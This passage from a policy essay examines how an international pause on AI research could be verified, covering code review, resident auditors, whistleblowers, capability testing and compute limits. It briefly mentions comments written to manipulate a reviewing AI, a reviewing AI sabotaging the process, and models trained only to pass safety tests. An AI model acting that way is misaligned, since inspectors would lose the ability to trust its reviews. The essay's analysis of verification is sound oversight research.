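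This evidence is only partly reassuring for inspectors. Researchers can discover a method without much computing even if its largest benefits may come at scale, as happened with the transformer. A hidden group could collect promising ideas on a few chips, but it would not know which would keep working in larger models. It would waste effort on some bad ideas and risk exposure when it tried to use a good one.

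Past research may also be a poor guide to research during a pause. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more computing each year. If a pause took that computing away, they would have reason to look for methods that work best on small clusters. Barnett considers such a shift plausible.

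### The catalog of 28 mechanisms

Scher sorts the mechanisms by what they target. Some would require companies and researchers able to do important banned research to declare themselves and accept monitoring. Others are meant to find people who do not declare themselves.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
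| Declared organizations | 12 | Code review, resident auditors, signed statements from employees, tests of models |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of what users ask models to do |
| Spread of knowledge and tools | 3 | Protecting training methods, keeping models that can do AI research from spreading |

Some methods of detecting banned AI research are familiar police or intelligence methods that governments could use immediately. Others, especially those that monitor how chips are being used, need years of development or depend on technology that does not yet work reliably.

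### Code review

Scher's first choice for declared organizations is an AI system that reads all their research and production code, along with experiment logs and internal documents. It would report possible violations without showing inspectors the organizations' trade secrets.

Renaming banned research would do little to hide it from a competent reviewer. Suppose a team puts a banned training method in a file called "safety filter", with comments saying that it removes harmful text. A reviewer that relied on names and comments would let it through, but one that followed the calculation would see that the program adjusts a model's parameters in an unfamiliar way.

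The team would do better to hide the code or interfere with the review. It could run the banned version on another machine, or write comments designed to manipulate the reviewing AI. Scher worries that the reviewing AI might itself sabotage the process, and that outsiders would struggle to confirm that every necessary review had happened.

Reframing is harder to catch because the same code can serve both permitted and banned purposes. A reviewer can work out what a program for filtering training data does, but would also need to know what the company plans to train on the filtered data.

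Inspectors could avoid some of these difficulties by checking the code for large training runs. A group that had developed a better method on hidden chips would want to use it on a big cluster, and under most agreements inspectors would monitor all the biggest clusters. They would compare the code with methods known before the pause and investigate anything new that might improve general-purpose AI. The group would have to disguise the method itself, not just its name, or give up most of its benefit.

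### Resident auditors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes similar inspectors for AI companies and data centers. They would work alongside the staff, question them and examine the equipment, which would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run.

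An auditor who attends meetings and sees daily work would quickly notice that a project had changed only its name. If its stated purpose had changed too, the auditor could ask what else the results could be used for. Reviewers of the Pentagon's AI projects in the 1970s had little reason to ask that. But auditors who spend years at a company may come to share its view of which projects are harmless, and a small group hidden elsewhere would have no auditor.

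One AI company now has some experience of this. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Access on this scale does not settle every question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic also kept most of the evidence METR had found most informative out of the published version, to avoid helping competitors. Government inspectors under a treaty could insist on sharing such evidence with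 one another, but every country would then worry about losing its companies' secrets.

Auditors and companies can also interpret a threshold differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thinks the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If a pause took effect at such a threshold, even auditors with excellent access might only be able to say that a violation was plausible.

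### Whistleblowers

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways of finding secret projects. Their main advantage is that they may know why a project changed its name. Every employee who has to learn a cover story could also reveal it. When the components of Total Information Awareness moved to a new sponsor, the messages telling staff to use the new names later became some of the best evidence that the work had continued.

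Scher suggests paying for information. A US program for reporting financial crimes gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money the government collects, protects their anonymity, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families, which would matter most where the state was running the project.

Relabeling could still defeat whistleblowing if it fooled the employees. A company might divide a banned project into parts and tell each team that its part was for safety testing. Engineers who believed this would not know there was anything to report. Teaching employees the rules would help. So would Scher's proposal that at least five employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no banned research is under way, since they would probably ask more questions before signing. Scher expects, however, that a highly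 competent violator could get around this.

Whistleblowers are less useful against very small groups, whose members may all be committed to the work. They would also be less useful if AI systems did most of the research, because a project with three people and thousands of copies of a model has only three potential informants.

### Tests for unexplained gains

An unexplained rise in a model's test scores would be grounds for investigation under a pause, and relabeling could not hide it from a tester with access to the model. The company could still claim that the model was unchanged and scored higher because it spent longer on each problem or had better instructions and tools, all of which a pause might permit. Inspectors would have to test the model under fixed conditions to check that claim.

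They would also need to test the models that companies use internally, not only the public ones. In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at the company's public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic was using internally.

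Even with full access, the measurements are imprecise. METR rates a model by how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the model can complete about half the time. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the model solved so much of the test that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Task lengths had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so this more than 12-fold range covers about two years of ordinary progress, and a violation that produced a year's worth of progress could easily have gone unnoticed. Kinniment and colleagues found that measurement has not become easier since.

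When evaluators run out of useful tests, they may have to depend on what the company tells them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that its models would automate research. The report relied partly on an employee survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests.

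METR also has doubts about its own methods. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that there was little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models acting against people's wishes, but they were not confident that their method would have detected a higher risk. They had seen only the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication, although it removed nothing. The review covered how models behave rather than how capable they are, but a reassuring capability test result is similarly weak evidence if the test might have missed the problem.

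Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety may be premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good results on safety tests are also harder to interpret than a count of chips, because training may only have taught the model to pass the tests.

### Better methods weaken a fixed limit

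Any research that inspectors miss makes the compute limit less effective. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. As it falls, a dangerous model may eventually need less computing than the limit allows, so governments have to lower the limit. Later, people may be able to train such a model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

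The second problem could arise soon. The sixteen H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year at 40% of full speed. Using them to match, within a year, a model that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train would require training methods 50 times as efficient.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Wait until 16 H100s can match a 10²⁵ FLOP run in a year | Wait for a 10²⁶ FLOP run |
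|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 60-fold | 11 months | 18 months |

These figures hold only if progress continues at its old pace, which a successful ban on research would prevent, and if small clusters benefit as much as large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at small scales, all improvements from 2012 to 2023 together cut the computing needed by less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the first wait in the table would be more than nine years. But a year on sixteen H100s is far more computing than they used in their experiments, so the true wait probably lies between the table's figure and this longer one.

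Governments could keep lowering the limit on training compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes running a broad set of capability tests and lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. The tests would only have to show that training had become more efficient, not identify every danger. But each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection, and if one gaming graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model, limits on compute would be close to useless.

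Groups could also train models on many small clusters connected over the internet. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the unusual traffic this creates, though a skilled group might disguise it. Barnett considers progress in training methods almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a better method once it has spread. Preventing a discovery therefore helps a pause more than catching the people responsible afterward.

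### How growing compute shortens the time to respond

More chips can weaken an agreement even if nobody finds a better method. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop trying to make AI more capable, but they keep building data centers, and total compute doubles every six months. If the trailing country secretly resumes research at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the other's frozen models. If it resumes after a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it has many more chips for the research.

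The other country has to discover the cheating within that time. If inspectors take an average of *D* months to find a violation, the chance that they find it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*w*/*D*). In Gan's example, a 32% chance is enough to deter cheating, because a country that gets caught returns to a race it likes less than the pause. As *w* shrinks, *D* has to shrink too to keep the chance of detection that high.

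| Months into the pause | Time needed to catch up (*w*) | Slowest average detection that deters cheating (*D*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Faster detection costs more, and in the example neither country would think it worth paying for detection that takes less than 18 months on average. The agreement needs faster detection than that from 18.9 months into the pause, and can then no longer sustain itself. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would make it unworkable from the first day.

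These dates are not forecasts. Gan took several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose, without data, how much each country values cooperating or winning. The model also assumes that a country suffers a decisive loss as soon as its rival overtakes its frozen models, and that the time available to respond to cheating by the *leading* country stays at 12 months. Even if a 32% chance of detection were enough to discourage a rational rival, 68% of attempts to cheat would succeed, which many governments would find unacceptable.

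The general point depends less on these numbers. In the model, response time shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so an agreement that also limited the number of new chips would last longer.

Gan assumes every finding is true and public. Relabeling would make matters worse, because a country accused of banned research could reply that the project was about medicine or safety. With six months to respond, an argument like the one over EcoHealth's virus experiments could last until the other country had caught up.

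### Criminal penalties

A ban might most affect people whom inspectors never visit. Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people can now advance the most capable AI. The guess that criminalization would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% assumes that most of them would obey the law.

By the lowest estimate Barnett cites, the computing needed for a given capability now halves about every seven to eight months. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, cutting effort to 10% would lengthen the halving time to about six years. But the first researchers on a problem usually achieve more than the last. Gan assumes that the pace of research depends on the square root of the computing devoted to it. If the same were true of effort in general, 10% of the effort would still produce 32% of the progress, and the halving time would be only two years. Effort would have to fall to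 1% for the halving time to reach six years.

These calculations assume that the remaining researchers are typical, but they would not be. They could not easily publish, recruit or learn from one another's failures, which would slow them down. Researchers in a government's secret laboratory, however, would have little to fear from that government's courts, and the laboratory might hire some of the best people. AI systems that could do research would also reduce the effect of criminal law, because a few people willing to break it could use these systems to do the work of many who are not.

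Criminal law would make relabeling riskier. Scher proposes that declared organizations register their research plans in advance. If banned research then took place, either officials had misjudged the plan or the researchers had bypassed registration, and the researchers would find it harder to claim an innocent misunderstanding. A misleading title in a compulsory registration could also be evidence of intent.

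### Privacy and open science

The same penalties would discourage some lawful research, particularly if the boundaries were vague. After the 2003 dispute over NIH grants, some of the affected scientists dropped studies even though the agency had canceled none. Researchers who faced prison instead of a lost grant would probably be even more cautious.

Monitoring would also be intrusive. Scher's catalog includes tracking software on researchers' computers and secure workplaces that ban personal phones. Some measures would affect the public as well. Training a leading model may take 10,000 chips or more, but a single small cluster can run it. If such a model could do AI research by itself, inspectors would need to know what people were asking it to do, and automated systems would have to screen users' conversations. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for surveillance or political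 repression, and prefers automated checks that show a human only material that looks suspicious.

Science would become less open, because researchers in monitored fields would submit their results for approval before publishing and would have to stop developing some code in public. This would slow the spread of dangerous methods but also remove one of the easiest ways to notice relabeling. International nuclear inspectors routinely read scientific papers for signs of undeclared work, and the researchers who studied NIH's rewritten grant summaries needed published articles and trial records to find out what had really changed. If only inspectors could read AI research, outside scientists could no longer check the inspectors' judgments about what was banned.
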